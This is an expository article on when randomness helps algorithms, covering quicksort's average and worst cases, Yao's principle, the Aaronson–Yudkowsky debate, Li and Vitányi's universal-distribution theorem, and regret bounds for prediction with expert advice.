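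If the same numbers are already in order, the first pivot is 1 and nothing is smaller. Quicksort uses six comparisons to remove one element, five to remove the next, and so on, for a total of 21. A sorted list of *n* elements takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 499,500 for *n* = 1,000. No list of 1,000 elements takes more, because they form 499,500 pairs and quicksort never compares the same pair twice.

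For a list in random order, the average follows from the probability that quicksort compares two particular elements. Suppose they would be in positions *i* and *j* of the sorted list, with *i* smaller than *j*. Quicksort compares them only if one of them becomes a pivot before any element that lies between them in value, because a pivot between them would send them to different sides. There are *j* − *i* + 1 elements in that range, and each is equally likely to become a pivot first, so the probability is 2/(*j* − *i* + 1). It is 1 for neighbours and 1/500 for the smallest and largest of 1,000 elements. Adding up these probabilities for all pairs gives an average of

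2(*n* + 1)*Hₙ* − 4*n* comparisons, where *Hₙ* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

For *n* = 1,000 this is about 10,986, or one forty-fifth of the cost of a sorted list.

Quicksort makes the maximum number of comparisons only if every pivot is the smallest or largest element of the part it splits. For 1,000 elements, this happens for about one ordering in 10^2267, so a uniform prior over orderings gives such lists practically no weight. But one of them is the sorted list, and Li and Vitanyi (1992) observe in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that the lists computers sort in practice are very likely to be sorted or nearly sorted. They say this is why programmers tend to use other methods or a randomised quicksort.

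Randomised quicksort picks each pivot at random from the elements being split. The probability of comparing two elements is still 2/(*j* − *i* + 1), but it now comes from the random pivots rather than the order of the list. The expected number of comparisons is therefore 10,986 for every list of 1,000 distinct elements, including a sorted one. The elements have to be distinct because a simple program puts all ties on the same side. If all 1,000 elements are equal, every pivot leaves the other elements together, and the program again makes 499,500 comparisons. Practical versions avoid this by collecting ties in a third group.

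### Maximum and expectation in either order

The number of comparisons made by randomised quicksort depends on the input and on the random choices. An analyst can take the average or the maximum over each, and the order matters when they average over one and maximise over the other. A commenter in *Can noise have power?*, a discussion on the forum Less Wrong, listed the six resulting criteria. The table applies them to random-pivot quicksort on 1,000 distinct elements, where *f*(*x*, *y*) is the number of comparisons for random choices *x* and input *y*. E is an average, and averages over inputs use the uniform prior.

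| Criterion | In words | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| E*ₓ* E*ᵧ* *f* | average over everything | 10,986 |
| max*ᵧ* E*ₓ* *f* | worst input, chosen before the random choices | 10,986 |
| E*ₓ* max*ᵧ* *f* | worst input, chosen after the random choices | 499,500 |
| max*ₓ* E*ᵧ* *f* | worst random choices, fixed before the input | 10,986 |
| E*ᵧ* max*ₓ* *f* | worst random choices for each input | 499,500 |
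| max*ₓ* max*ᵧ* *f* | worst input and worst random choices | 499,500 |

An adversary who has to supply the list before the program picks its pivots can't increase the expected running time, because it is the same for every list. An adversary who sees the random choices first can arrange the list so that each pivot is the smallest element left. Theorists define the worst-case expected running time of a randomised algorithm as max*ᵧ* E*ₓ* *f*.

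This criterion needs no prior over inputs, but it assumes that the inputs are independent of the random choices, which isn't always true. Another commenter in the thread recalls a rock-paper-scissors programming contest where one entry worked out the state of the random number generator and played whatever would beat the generator's next move. Most computers produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone who learns the seed before submitting a list can make quicksort do 499,500 comparisons instead of 10,986.

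### Yao's principle

The contest between a program and an adversary is a game of the kind that von Neumann's minimax theorem covers. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games* describes how Andrew Yao set it up. One player chooses a deterministic algorithm from a given class, the other chooses an input of a given size, and the first pays the second the cost of running that algorithm on that input. A randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones, and a prior is a random choice among inputs. Yao's principle is the minimax theorem for this game, with costs in place of payoffs:

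*the minimum, over randomised algorithms, of the highest expected cost on any input = the maximum, over priors, of the lowest average cost of any deterministic algorithm.*

Theorists mainly use the principle to prove lower bounds on the expected cost of randomised algorithms. They choose a convenient prior and prove that every deterministic algorithm has an average cost of at least C under it. No randomised algorithm can then guarantee an expected cost below C on every input.

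For sorting, the uniform prior works well. A comparison has two possible results, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* orderings. Since 1,000 elements have 1,000! orderings, any deterministic comparison sort needs at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,529, comparisons on average. By Yao's principle, no randomised comparison sort can guarantee an expected count below 8,529 either. Random-pivot quicksort is within 29% of that limit.

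A deterministic algorithm can get closer still. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges them, never needs more than 8,977 comparisons for 1,000 elements. Sorting therefore doesn't need randomness to have a good worst case. Programmers often prefer quicksort anyway because it rearranges the list in place, while merge sort normally copies it to other memory.

### The Aaronson–Yudkowsky debate

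In November 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued in a blog post that randomness never makes an algorithm more intelligent. In his words, "noise hath no power". His example was the weighted majority algorithm, which combines the advice of several predictors. Textbook proofs give a better bound for the randomised version. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed in the comments, and *Can noise have power?* reprints much of their exchange.

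Aaronson granted that randomness never helps under an average-case criterion. A randomised algorithm's average number of steps is a weighted average of the numbers for deterministic algorithms, so at least one of those algorithms does at least as well. But randomness can help enormously under the worst-case criterion. Suppose either *n*/3 or 2*n*/3 of a string's *n* bits are ones, and the task is to find out which by looking at as few bits as possible.

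For any deterministic method, there is a string on which the first 2*n*/3 bits it looks at are half ones and half zeros. The remaining *n*/3 bits could then be all ones or all zeros, so the method needs 2*n*/3 + 1 looks, or 2,000,001 for a string of three million bits. A randomised method can look at 1,001 random positions and answer with the more common value. Its probability of error is below 10^(−25) on every string, however long.

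One commenter objected that this compares a method that is always right with one that is almost always right. The objection is fair, but another of Aaronson's examples avoids it. Exactly *n*/4 of a string's *n* bits are 1s, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to determine which half. Finding any 1 gives the answer with certainty. A deterministic method may have to check *n*/4 + 1 bits, while checking bits at random finds a 1 after four checks on average, whatever the string. But if the 1s are scattered at random within their half, a deterministic method that alternates between the halves also needs only about four checks on average. Randomness therefore loses its advantage under a suitable prior, as Aaronson had granted.

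Both examples count only how often the algorithm looks at the input. Nobody knows whether randomness ever reduces total running time by more than a polynomial factor. This is the question of whether P = BPP, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems that deterministic algorithms can solve in polynomial time, and BPP is the class that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error on every input. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that the two are equal if some problem solvable in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) reports that an overwhelming number of computer scientists believe, "through clenched teeth", that the two are equal.

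Proving it by this route would require much better circuit bounds than anyone has. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best lower bound for any problem in P is about 3.5*n* gates for *n* input bits. Even for exponential-time computation with extra help from an oracle, the best bound grows only slightly faster than *n*, and it depends on a recent algorithm from OpenAI. If P equals BPP, Yudkowsky would be right that randomness is never essential for polynomial running time, but the deterministic replacement could still be slower or very hard to find.

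Yudkowsky objected to the worst-case criterion but did not dispute any of Aaronson's mathematics. A worst-case bound for a randomised algorithm treats the environment as an adversary of unlimited intelligence who can read everything in the program except its random bits, and most environments are nothing like this. If deterministic choices keep going wrong in an environment that isn't hostile, they must conflict with some regularity in it, and Yudkowsky expected that regularity to usually be worth exploiting.

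Sorting offers a good example in his favour. Timsort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002, first looks for stretches of the list that are already in order. On a sorted list of 1,000 elements, it finishes after 999 comparisons. Randomised quicksort still takes about 10,986, because its random pivots keep sorted lists from being especially slow but make it treat them like shuffled ones.

Aaronson answered that a designer can do this only after working out the distribution of inputs. Programmers normally have only a vague idea of what a typical input will be, and their programs have to work anyway. He said theorists use the worst case because "we lack the self-confidence to impose any particular prior on the inputs", not because they believe in an adversary. He added that people have run into strange problems when the deterministic formulas used in place of randomness interacted badly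 with simulations and hashing, a method of storing data.

The history of quicksort supports him too. A common fix is to use the median of the first, middle and last elements as the pivot, which works well on sorted lists. But another commenter mentions "median of 3 killers", lists built to make this version slow, which an attacker could send to a server. Random pivots protect against both kinds of list, even if the programmer hasn't thought of either.

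For a sorting routine that strangers will use, Aaronson's position seems stronger, since random pivots add almost no computation and the designer can't observe future inputs. Yudkowsky's is stronger when the designer has good information about the inputs, as Peters did about partly ordered lists. The argument that some deterministic algorithm is always at least as good on average proves that a suitable choice of pivots exists for each prior. Finding it requires knowing the prior and doing the search, so the argument doesn't settle which position is better.

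### Li and Vitányi's theorem

In the debate, Yudkowsky said that a distribution over environments should contain "correlations and structure", unlike a stream of random bits. The universal distribution is one way to assume structure without specifying what kind. It gives a sorted list far more weight than a typical shuffled one, because a short program can print the sorted list. This is bad for the version of quicksort that always uses the first element as its pivot, since that version is slow on sorted lists.

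Li and Vitányi proved that, for any algorithm that halts on all inputs, the average running time over inputs of length *n*, weighted by the universal distribution, is at least a fixed fraction of the worst-case running time for that length. Their proof has four steps and uses *T(n)*, the worst-case running time for inputs of length *n*, and *aₙ*, the total universal weight of those inputs.

1. A program can find a slowest input of length *n* by running the algorithm on every input of that length and keeping the first one that takes *T(n)* steps. The search may take an absurdly long time, but Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the length of a program and not on its speed.
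2. Define a distribution *P* that moves the entire weight *aₙ* onto that slowest input, for every *n*. *P* is lower semicomputable, because a program can find the input and can approximate *aₙ* from below.
3. The universal distribution dominates every lower semicomputable distribution, so it gives the slowest input at least *aₙ*/*c*, where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n*.
4. The slowest input therefore has at least 1/*c* of the weight at its length. This alone makes the average at least *T(n)*/*c*, and the average obviously can't exceed *T(n)*.

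First-element quicksort therefore takes a number of steps proportional to *n*² on average under this prior. Li and Vitányi also apply the theorem to NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves any of these problems in polynomial time on average under the universal distribution.

Randomised quicksort still makes only about 2*n* ln *n* comparisons on average under this prior, because that is its expected number on every list of distinct elements. So someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that one should choose a prior, and chooses this one, has a reason to want Aaronson's worst-case guarantees without believing in an adversary. The commenter who listed the six criteria independently found a slightly weaker version of the theorem, also using quicksort, and concluded that if randomness ever improves the worst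 case exponentially, no deterministic algorithm can match the randomised one under this prior.

This is consistent with the rule that randomness never helps on average, which applies to each *n* separately. For any given *n*, some fixed set of pivot choices does as well as random ones. But a single program that fixes its pivots for every *n* is a deterministic quicksort, and it is slow on some lists. A program can find those lists, so they too receive a constant share of the weight.

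### A constant that can swamp the theorem

The constant *c* doubles with each extra bit in the shortest description of *P*, which in the proof includes the algorithm itself. If that description takes 1,000 bits, which is very short for a program, the guaranteed share of the slowest input is about 10^(−301). The slowest list of 1,000 elements takes 499,500 comparisons, so its guaranteed contribution to the average is practically zero. Even with a share of 2^(−20), or about one in a million, the slow lists would not dominate quicksort's average until they had about 76 million elements.

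The true share of the sorted list is probably much larger than the proof guarantees, since "count from 1 to *n*" is a shorter description than an exhaustive search for the slowest input. But the exact share depends on the choice of universal machine. The algorithm also has to stay fixed as *n* grows, because if a programmer writes new code for each length, the descriptions can get longer and *c* can grow with them.

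Li and Vitányi thought their theorem had practical importance. Inputs usually come from some computable process, and they showed that a string drawn from such a process probably has a probability close to its universal weight. They concluded that averages under the universal distribution are more meaningful than averages under the uniform one. This seems to go too far. The uniform distribution is computable, and first-element quicksort is fast on average under it. Because the universal distribution dominates every computable distribution, an algorithm that is fast under the universal distribution is fast, up to a constant, under all of them, but one that is slow under it may still be fast under the distribution that a particular user faces.

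### Distributions that a computer can sample

It is also impossible to draw test inputs from the universal distribution. Running programs written by coin tosses would produce strings with about the right weights, but some of these programs never halt, and no general test can identify them. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, present a version of the theorem for algorithms that are always fast but sometimes wrong. If the inputs such an algorithm gets wrong have a total probability of at most 1/*n*³ at each length *n*, it gets only finitely many wrong. Otherwise a short program could find the first of these inputs at each length, which would give that input more weight than the bound allows. They then turn to samplable distributions, from which a program can draw inputs in polynomial time, partly because any distribution that occurs in nature should arguably be samplable.

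Distributions that are easy to compute cannot fully replace the universal distribution. In *The Complexity of Malign Ensembles*, Miltersen (1990) called a distribution malign for a class of algorithms if it makes the average running time of each algorithm in the class match its worst case. He proved that no distribution computable in polynomial time is malign for the class of algorithms that take more than linear time.

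Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, replaced the Kolmogorov complexity *K(x)* in the universal distribution with the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within a polynomial number of steps. Under an unproved assumption about the hardness of certain problems, the resulting distribution is samplable and dominates all other samplable ones. Under a similar assumption, as *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) explains, a problem is easy on average for every samplable distribution exactly when some algorithm solves each input *x* in time

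2^O(*K*^poly(*x*) − *K(x)* + log |*x*|).

Here *K*^poly(*x*) is the length of the shortest fast program for *x*, |*x*| is the length of *x*, and O hides a constant factor. The difference between the two complexities is small for a sorted list, which has a short, fast program, and for a typical shuffled list, which has no short program at all. Only an input with a short slow program and no short fast one can take a very long time. The slowest input in Li and Vitányi's proof may be of this kind, because the program that finds it searches every input of that length. This is how a problem could be easy on every samplable distribution and still be hard in the worst case.

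It is not known whether that can happen for NP, or for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger family of problems that includes questions such as whether some move wins against every reply. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average for all samplable distributions, then each has a worst-case algorithm that takes 2^O(*n*/log *n*) steps. At *n* = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is about 2^100, compared with 2^1000 for an exhaustive search, but it is still far from polynomial. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues proved in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) that improving this to polynomial time is equivalent to a statement about short programs. The statement is that if a fast algorithm can distinguish strings that have a short program running in time *t* from strings that have none even when the limit is a power of *t*, then a fast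 algorithm can also do this when the second limit is only *t* plus a polynomial in the string's length. In both cases the programs may consult an oracle for problems in the hierarchy. Goldberg and colleagues did not prove the statement itself, but they showed that any proof must use techniques that fail when every algorithm has access to the same arbitrary oracle, which rules out many standard methods.

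### A conjecture about planning agents

Cole Wyeth, a researcher in agent foundations, has suggested that Li and Vitányi's theorem might extend from algorithms to agents that plan. Under this conjecture, a computable planner facing environments drawn from the universal distribution should plan pessimistically, and perhaps randomise, even though it aims for a good average result. If this is right, it could give a Bayesian justification for worst-case reasoning under deep uncertainty, including maximin planning with sets of priors. The conjecture is unproved; Wyeth wrote rough notes towards a weak form of it, then set the project aside and invited others to take it up.

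One obstacle is that the theorem relates each algorithm's average to its own worst case, with a constant that differs between algorithms. Two policies could therefore rank differently by average result than by worst result. Another obstacle is that running times can grow without limit, while many models of agents keep the total reward between fixed bounds. A slow input with one millionth of the weight eventually dominates the average running time if the worst case grows fast enough, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an environment with that weight can change the average by at most one millionth.

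## Expert advice: guarantees that hold for every sequence

Worst-case performance is not a useful way to judge a program that predicts a sequence of bits, such as whether it rains each day. An adversary can make every guess of a deterministic predictor wrong by running the predictor on the bits so far and choosing the opposite of its next guess. By the worst-case criterion, the best deterministic weather model is therefore no better than a program that always guesses 0. Flipping a coin for every guess gives the best guarantee, as in the one-bit game, but it ignores the data.

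Regret is a more useful criterion. In prediction with expert advice, the forecaster has a list of experts, which may be people, formulas or programs, and sees all their predictions before making each of its own. The forecaster's regret is its number of errors minus the best expert's number on the same sequence. Regret can therefore be small even when the forecaster makes many errors, if every expert makes many too.

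The list must leave out most predictors. For every sequence, some predictor outputs exactly that sequence, so a list of all predictors would always contain one with no errors, and regret would again equal the learner's number of errors. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, describe this as a severe form of overfitting.

### The weighted majority algorithm

Suppose the forecaster knows that one of *N* experts never makes a mistake, but not which one. It can follow the majority of the experts that have been right every time so far. Each wrong guess then eliminates at least half of them, so the forecaster makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes, or 6 for 100 experts.

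This method breaks down if every expert is wrong at least once, because nobody is left to follow. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, solve the problem by reducing an expert's influence after a mistake instead of removing the expert:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Add up the weights of the experts that predict 1 and of those that predict 0, and guess the bit with the larger total.
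3. When the actual bit is known, multiply the weight of every expert that was wrong by a fixed number β between 0 and 1.
4. Return to step 2 for the next bit.

The table shows a run with β = 1/2 on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. One expert always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and the third predicts 1 in the first round and the opposite of the previous bit after that. The weights are those at the start of each round.

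| Round | "Always 1" | "Always 0" | "Opposite" | Total for 1 | Total for 0 | Guess | Actual bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 1 | 1 |

The sequence seems to alternate at first, so "Opposite" dominates the vote. After two mistakes in rounds 4 and 5, the forecaster switches to "Always 1", which is wrong only once in the whole run. The forecaster's regret is 2 − 1 = 1.

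A bound on the number of mistakes follows from the total weight. Whenever the forecaster is wrong, experts with at least half of the weight were wrong too, and they lose half of what they had. The total therefore falls by at least a quarter, and after *m* mistakes it is at most *N*(3/4)^*m*. If the best expert has made *m*\* mistakes, its own weight is still (1/2)^*m*\*, and the total can't be smaller than that. Solving for *m* gives

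*m* ≤ 2.41 × (*m*\* + log₂ *N*).

If the best of 100 experts is wrong 20 times, the forecaster makes at most 64 mistakes. This bound holds for every sequence of any length and requires no prior.

Choosing β closer to 1 lowers the factor of 2.41 towards 2 but enlarges the log *N* term. No deterministic algorithm can get the factor below 2. If one expert always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1, one of them is right at least half the time, while an adversary can make a deterministic forecaster wrong every time.

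### Hedge: following a random expert

The forecaster can avoid this factor of 2 by randomising. In the version now usually called Hedge, it picks one expert in each round, with probability proportional to the expert's weight, and copies that expert's prediction. It then multiplies each wrong expert's weight by *e*^(−η), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove a bound on the expected regret by tracking the total weight again. If the experts that are wrong in some round hold a fraction *p* of the weight, the forecaster errs with probability *p*, and the logarithm of the total weight falls by at least η*p* − η²/8. After *T* rounds with *E* expected errors, the logarithm is at most ln *N* − η*E* + η²*T*/8. The best expert alone keeps it at −η*m*\* or higher. Combining the two gives

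*E* − *m*\* ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

The first term is large if the learning rate is low, because the forecaster then takes a long time to find the best expert. The second is large if the rate is high, because the forecaster then overreacts to single mistakes. The rate that makes the sum smallest is √(8 ln *N*/*T*), and the bound becomes

expected regret ≤ √((*T*/2) ln *N*).

For *T* = 10,000 rounds and *N* = 100 experts, each mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 6%, and the expected regret is at most 152. If the best expert is wrong 3,000 times, Hedge's expected number of errors is at most 3,152. Over a million rounds the regret bound rises to 1,517, but it falls from 1.5% to 0.15% of the rounds. The actual number of errors can exceed the expected number, but in the 10,000-round example there is a 99% chance that it does so by no more than 152.

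As with randomised quicksort, the guarantee depends on when the adversary acts. The adversary may know all the weights and react to the forecaster's earlier choices, but it must fix the next bit before the forecaster picks an expert. This is the difference between the two versions of weighted majority that Yudkowsky and Aaronson argued about. The same bound holds without randomness if the forecaster can make fractional predictions. It then announces the weighted average of the experts' predictions, say 0.7, and its loss is the distance between that number and the actual bit.

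James Hannan had already shown in 1957 that a forecaster can make its regret per round shrink to zero. His forecaster adds random noise to each expert's error count and copies the expert with the lowest total, so an adversary can't tell which expert it will copy. Without the noise, the forecaster would copy whichever expert had made the fewest errors so far, and an adversary could keep its regret per round from shrinking to zero by always making that expert wrong. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that Hannan's simple method does about as well as weighting the experts.

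Hedge's learning rate depends on *T*, which a forecaster may not know in advance. Gradually lowering the rate removes the need to know *T* but roughly doubles the bound, to 304 in the example.

Researchers have since worked out more exactly how much randomness helps. In 1996 Cesa-Bianchi, Freund, Helmbold and Warmuth improved the deterministic mistake bound by using sums of binomial coefficients as weights. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) gives an optimal randomised rule and proves that its expected mistake bound is half that deterministic bound, apart from negligible terms. The result holds for any number of experts and any number of mistakes by the best one.

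### Why coin flips rule out a much better bound

Suppose the outcomes are 10,000 fair coin flips and each of the 100 experts also guesses by flipping a coin. Any forecaster makes 5,000 errors on average. So does each expert, with a standard deviation of 50, but the luckiest of the 100 typically does about 2.5 standard deviations better, which is 125 fewer errors. The average regret of any forecaster is therefore about 125. Some combination of outcomes and advice must give at least the average regret, so no algorithm can guarantee regret below about 125, and Hedge guarantees at most 152.

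The gap closes as *N* and *T* grow. With many experts, the luckiest one beats the average by about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations, and one standard deviation is √*T*/2. Their product is √((*T*/2) ln *N*), which equals Hedge's bound. Like proofs by Yao's principle, this argument doesn't assume that real outcomes are coin flips.

The best expert in this example has no skill, but its lucky guesses still count towards the forecaster's regret. Much smaller bounds are possible if some expert makes few errors. If the forecaster knows that the best expert will make *m*\* errors, it can choose a learning rate that keeps its expected regret below √(2*m*\* ln *N*) + ln *N*. For *m*\* = 100 and 100 experts, this bound is about 35, however many rounds there are.

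### Logarithmic loss and the mixture inequality

Weather forecasters usually give a probability of rain. The standard way to score such forecasts is logarithmic loss, which is log₂(1/*p*) bits if the forecaster gave probability *p* to what happened. A forecaster who says 80% loses 0.32 bits if it rains and 2.32 bits if it doesn't. Because the probabilities of successive outcomes multiply, the losses add up to log₂(1/*P*), where *P* is the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. A compression program that uses the same forecasts needs almost exactly this many bits to store the sequence.

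Suppose expert *i* gives the sequence *x* probability *Pᵢ(x)*. The forecaster chooses positive weights *wᵢ* that add up to 1 and predicts with the mixture

*P(x)* = *w*₁*P*₁*(x)* + *w*₂*P*₂*(x)* + …

No term in this sum is negative, so *P(x)* is at least *wᵢPᵢ(x)* for every expert *i*. Taking logarithms gives the mixture inequality:

ln(1/*P(x)*) ≤ ln(1/*Pᵢ(x)*) + ln(1/*wᵢ*).

On every sequence, the mixture therefore loses at most ln(1/*wᵢ*) more than expert *i*. Betting makes this intuitive. If a gambler gives each expert *i* a share *wᵢ* of a starting fortune to bet independently, the gambler always has at least *wᵢ* times what expert *i* would have with the entire fortune.

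The forecaster can work one outcome at a time. Before each outcome, it averages the experts' probabilities using their current weights. Afterwards, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the expert gave to the outcome and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with the *wᵢ* as the prior, and also the exponential weighting used in Hedge with η = 1.

The weights *wᵢ* can be read as a list of regret allowances. An expert with weight 1/2 has an allowance of 1 bit, and one with weight 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Since the weights can't add up to more than 1, a smaller allowance for one expert means a larger one for others. A Bayesian would read *wᵢ* as the probability that expert *i* describes the true environment, but the derivation doesn't assume realizability, so the sequence may come from a process that resembles none of the experts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi therefore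 avoid most Bayesian vocabulary, although they use the same formulas as Bayesian statisticians.

The list of experts can also be infinite, but their allowances can't all be equal. Littlestone and Warmuth consider the weights 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which add up to 1. Under logarithmic loss, these give the first expert an allowance of 1 bit and the thousandth about 20 bits. Another of their choices, (1/2)^*i*, would give the thousandth expert 1,000 bits. Their deterministic algorithm has to keep more experts active as it makes more mistakes, and the steeper (1/2)^*i* weights keep that number much smaller, so the choice of prior depends partly on computing time.

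An irrelevant alternative harms the mixture less than policy D harmed the minimax-regret choice in the first section. If a forecaster gives a new expert 1% of the weight and scales down the others in proportion, each old expert's allowance rises by only 0.015 bits.

With equal weights on 100 experts, the regret is at most 6.6 bits for a sequence of any length, while Hedge's bound grows with √*T*. Vladimir Vovk worked out which loss functions allow a regret bound that doesn't grow with *T*. Squared error is one of them, with a bound of (ln *N*)/2, or 2.3 for 100 experts.

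This is because these losses favor compromise. Suppose half of the weight is on experts who say 0 and half on experts who say 1. If the forecaster says 1/2, its squared error is 1/4, while the experts' average is 1/2. Whenever the experts disagree, the forecaster does better than their average, which makes up for the time it takes to find the best one. If the loss is instead the distance from the actual bit, the forecaster's loss is 1/2, the same as the experts' average, so compromising doesn't help.

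### The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator

Many natural classes contain a continuum of experts. For example, each constant expert always gives the next bit the same probability θ of being 1, and there is one such expert for every θ between 0 and 1. The forecaster can't give each of them a positive weight, but it can average their probabilities over θ.

Averaging uniformly leads to a rule associated with Laplace. After *a* ones in *n* bits, the next bit is 1 with probability (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Rafail Krichevsky and Victor Trofimov proposed giving more weight to values of θ near 0 and 1, in proportion to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). The rule becomes

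probability that the next bit is 1 = (*a* + 1/2)/(*n* + 1).

For the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, the estimator gives the first 1 a probability of 1/2 and the second 1 a probability of 1.5/2 = 3/4. The 0 gets 0.5/3 = 1/6, and the final 1 gets 2.5/4 = 5/8. The product is 5/128, a loss of 4.68 bits. The best constant expert in hindsight has θ = 3/4 and gives the sequence a probability of 27/256, a loss of 3.25 bits. The regret is therefore 1.43 bits.

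In general, the estimator's probability for a sequence of *n* bits is never less than 1/(2√*n*) times the best constant expert's. Taking logarithms gives

regret ≤ ½ log₂ *n* + 1 bits,

which is about 6 bits for *n* = 1,000. At *n* = 1 the bound is exact, because the estimator loses 1 bit on the first symbol and the best expert loses nothing.

Laplace's rule has a worse guarantee. On a sequence of 1,000 ones, its regret is about 10 bits, compared with 5.8 for the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. Laplace's rule is better on balanced sequences, with 4.7 bits against 5.3 if there are 500 ones and 500 zeros. Someone who strongly expected balanced sequences could reasonably prefer it, despite its higher regret on sequences that are almost all ones or almost all zeros.

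The smallest worst-case regret that any forecaster can guarantee at this length is about 5.3 bits. Yuri Shtarkov, whom Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit with pioneering the study of worst-case regret under logarithmic loss, found the forecaster that achieves it. It gives each sequence a probability proportional to the highest probability any expert gives it, so its regret is the same on every sequence. But it requires *n* in advance, and computing its predictions directly means summing a number of terms that grows exponentially with *n*. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator needs only two counts, and its regret here is at most about half a bit higher.

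Thomas Cover applied similar mixtures to investment. Merhav and Feder explain that the experts here are all the ways to divide money among a set of stocks in fixed proportions, and the investor competes with the best fixed division in hindsight.

### The redundancy–capacity theorem

Allowances can also be chosen to make the worst expected regret as small as possible. Suppose the data do come from one of several known sources, but the forecaster doesn't know which. Its expected regret against the true source is called redundancy, because it is the average number of extra bits that a compression program uses. The redundancy–capacity theorem is

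*the minimum, over forecasters, of the highest expected regret under any source = the maximum, over priors, of the lowest average regret of any forecaster.*

This is the minimax theorem from the first section, with the forecaster's regret as the environment's payoff. For a given prior, the mixture weighted by that prior has the lowest average regret. The minimax forecaster is therefore the mixture weighted by the least favourable prior.

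A small example shows how the prior equalises the regrets. A forecaster has to predict a single bit from one of two sources. Source A always produces a 0, and source B flips a fair coin. With equal weights, the mixture assigns probability 1/4 to a 1. Its regret is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits if the source is A and 0.208 bits on average if it is B. With weights of 3/5 on A and 2/5 on B, the probability of a 1 drops to 1/5, and the expected regret is 0.322 bits for both sources. Any other prediction has a higher expected regret for one of the two.

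The word "capacity" comes from communication theory, where the right-hand side of the equation is the largest number of bits per use that someone could reliably send over a noisy channel by choosing the source and letting the receiver see only the data. The capacity is close to log₂ *N* if the receiver can easily tell from the data which of *N* sources produced them, and zero if the sources are all the same. It depends on how many sources are effectively different, not on how different they are. For example, if one source produces only zeros and another only ones, an equal mixture of the two still has a regret of at most 1 bit. Merhav and Feder credit Robert Gallager with first noticing that the two sides of the equation are equal, a result that Boris Ryabko and others later found independently.

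The objection that a least favourable prior may concentrate on cases nobody expects is weaker here. Merhav and Feder report that if the capacity keeps growing with the amount of data, no forecaster can have regret noticeably below the capacity except on sources whose total weight under the least favourable prior shrinks towards zero. The minimax value is therefore close to the best possible for most sources in the class, as weighted by that prior.

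For constant experts, the prior behind the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator is nearly least favourable on long sequences. It gives slightly too little weight to experts whose probabilities are near 0 or 1, so the estimator's regret on a sequence of 1,000 ones is 5.8 bits, while the best possible guarantee over all sequences of that length is 5.3. If the bits are flips of a biased coin, the best guarantee on expected regret for 1,000 flips is about 4.6 bits. Extending the guarantee to arbitrary sequences therefore adds only about 0.7 bits, which seems a small increase for not having to assume that the bits come from a coin.

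### What a small regret leaves open

A forecaster with low regret can still predict badly if all of its experts do. On the 1,000-bit sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the best constant expert always predicts 1/2 and loses 1,000 bits. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator loses about 1,005, so its regret is only about 5 bits even though it misses an obvious pattern. Averaged over all possible sequences, every predictor of bits is wrong half the time, and the no-free-lunch theorems show this in a more general form. Regret bounds are compatible with this result because the simple experts do no better on most sequences.

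Experts that can also use the previous bit form a larger class, and some of them predict the pattern. To compete with this class, the forecaster can keep one pair of counts for bits that follow a 0 and another for bits that follow a 1. The regret bound for 1,000 bits rises to about 11 bits, but the total loss on the alternating sequence falls from 1,005 bits to about 11.

There is a limit to how many previous bits the experts can usefully look at. If they look at ten, the forecaster needs 1,024 pairs of counts and loses 1 bit the first time it uses each pair. Some sequences of 1,000 bits never repeat a ten-bit block, so the forecaster predicts 1/2 every time and loses 1,000 bits, while the best expert in the class loses nothing. The regret bound still holds, but it is no better than the bound for always predicting 1/2.

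Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, built a predictor from the Lempel–Ziv compression method without fixing the memory in advance. Its fraction of errors on any infinite sequence approaches that of the best predictor with a finite memory of any size. This guarantee holds only in the limit, and for such large classes there is normally no bound that holds for all sequences after a given number of bits. The mixture inequality does give such a bound, with a different allowance for each expert, and it applies even to a list of all computable predictors. Solomonoff's predictor uses this idea.

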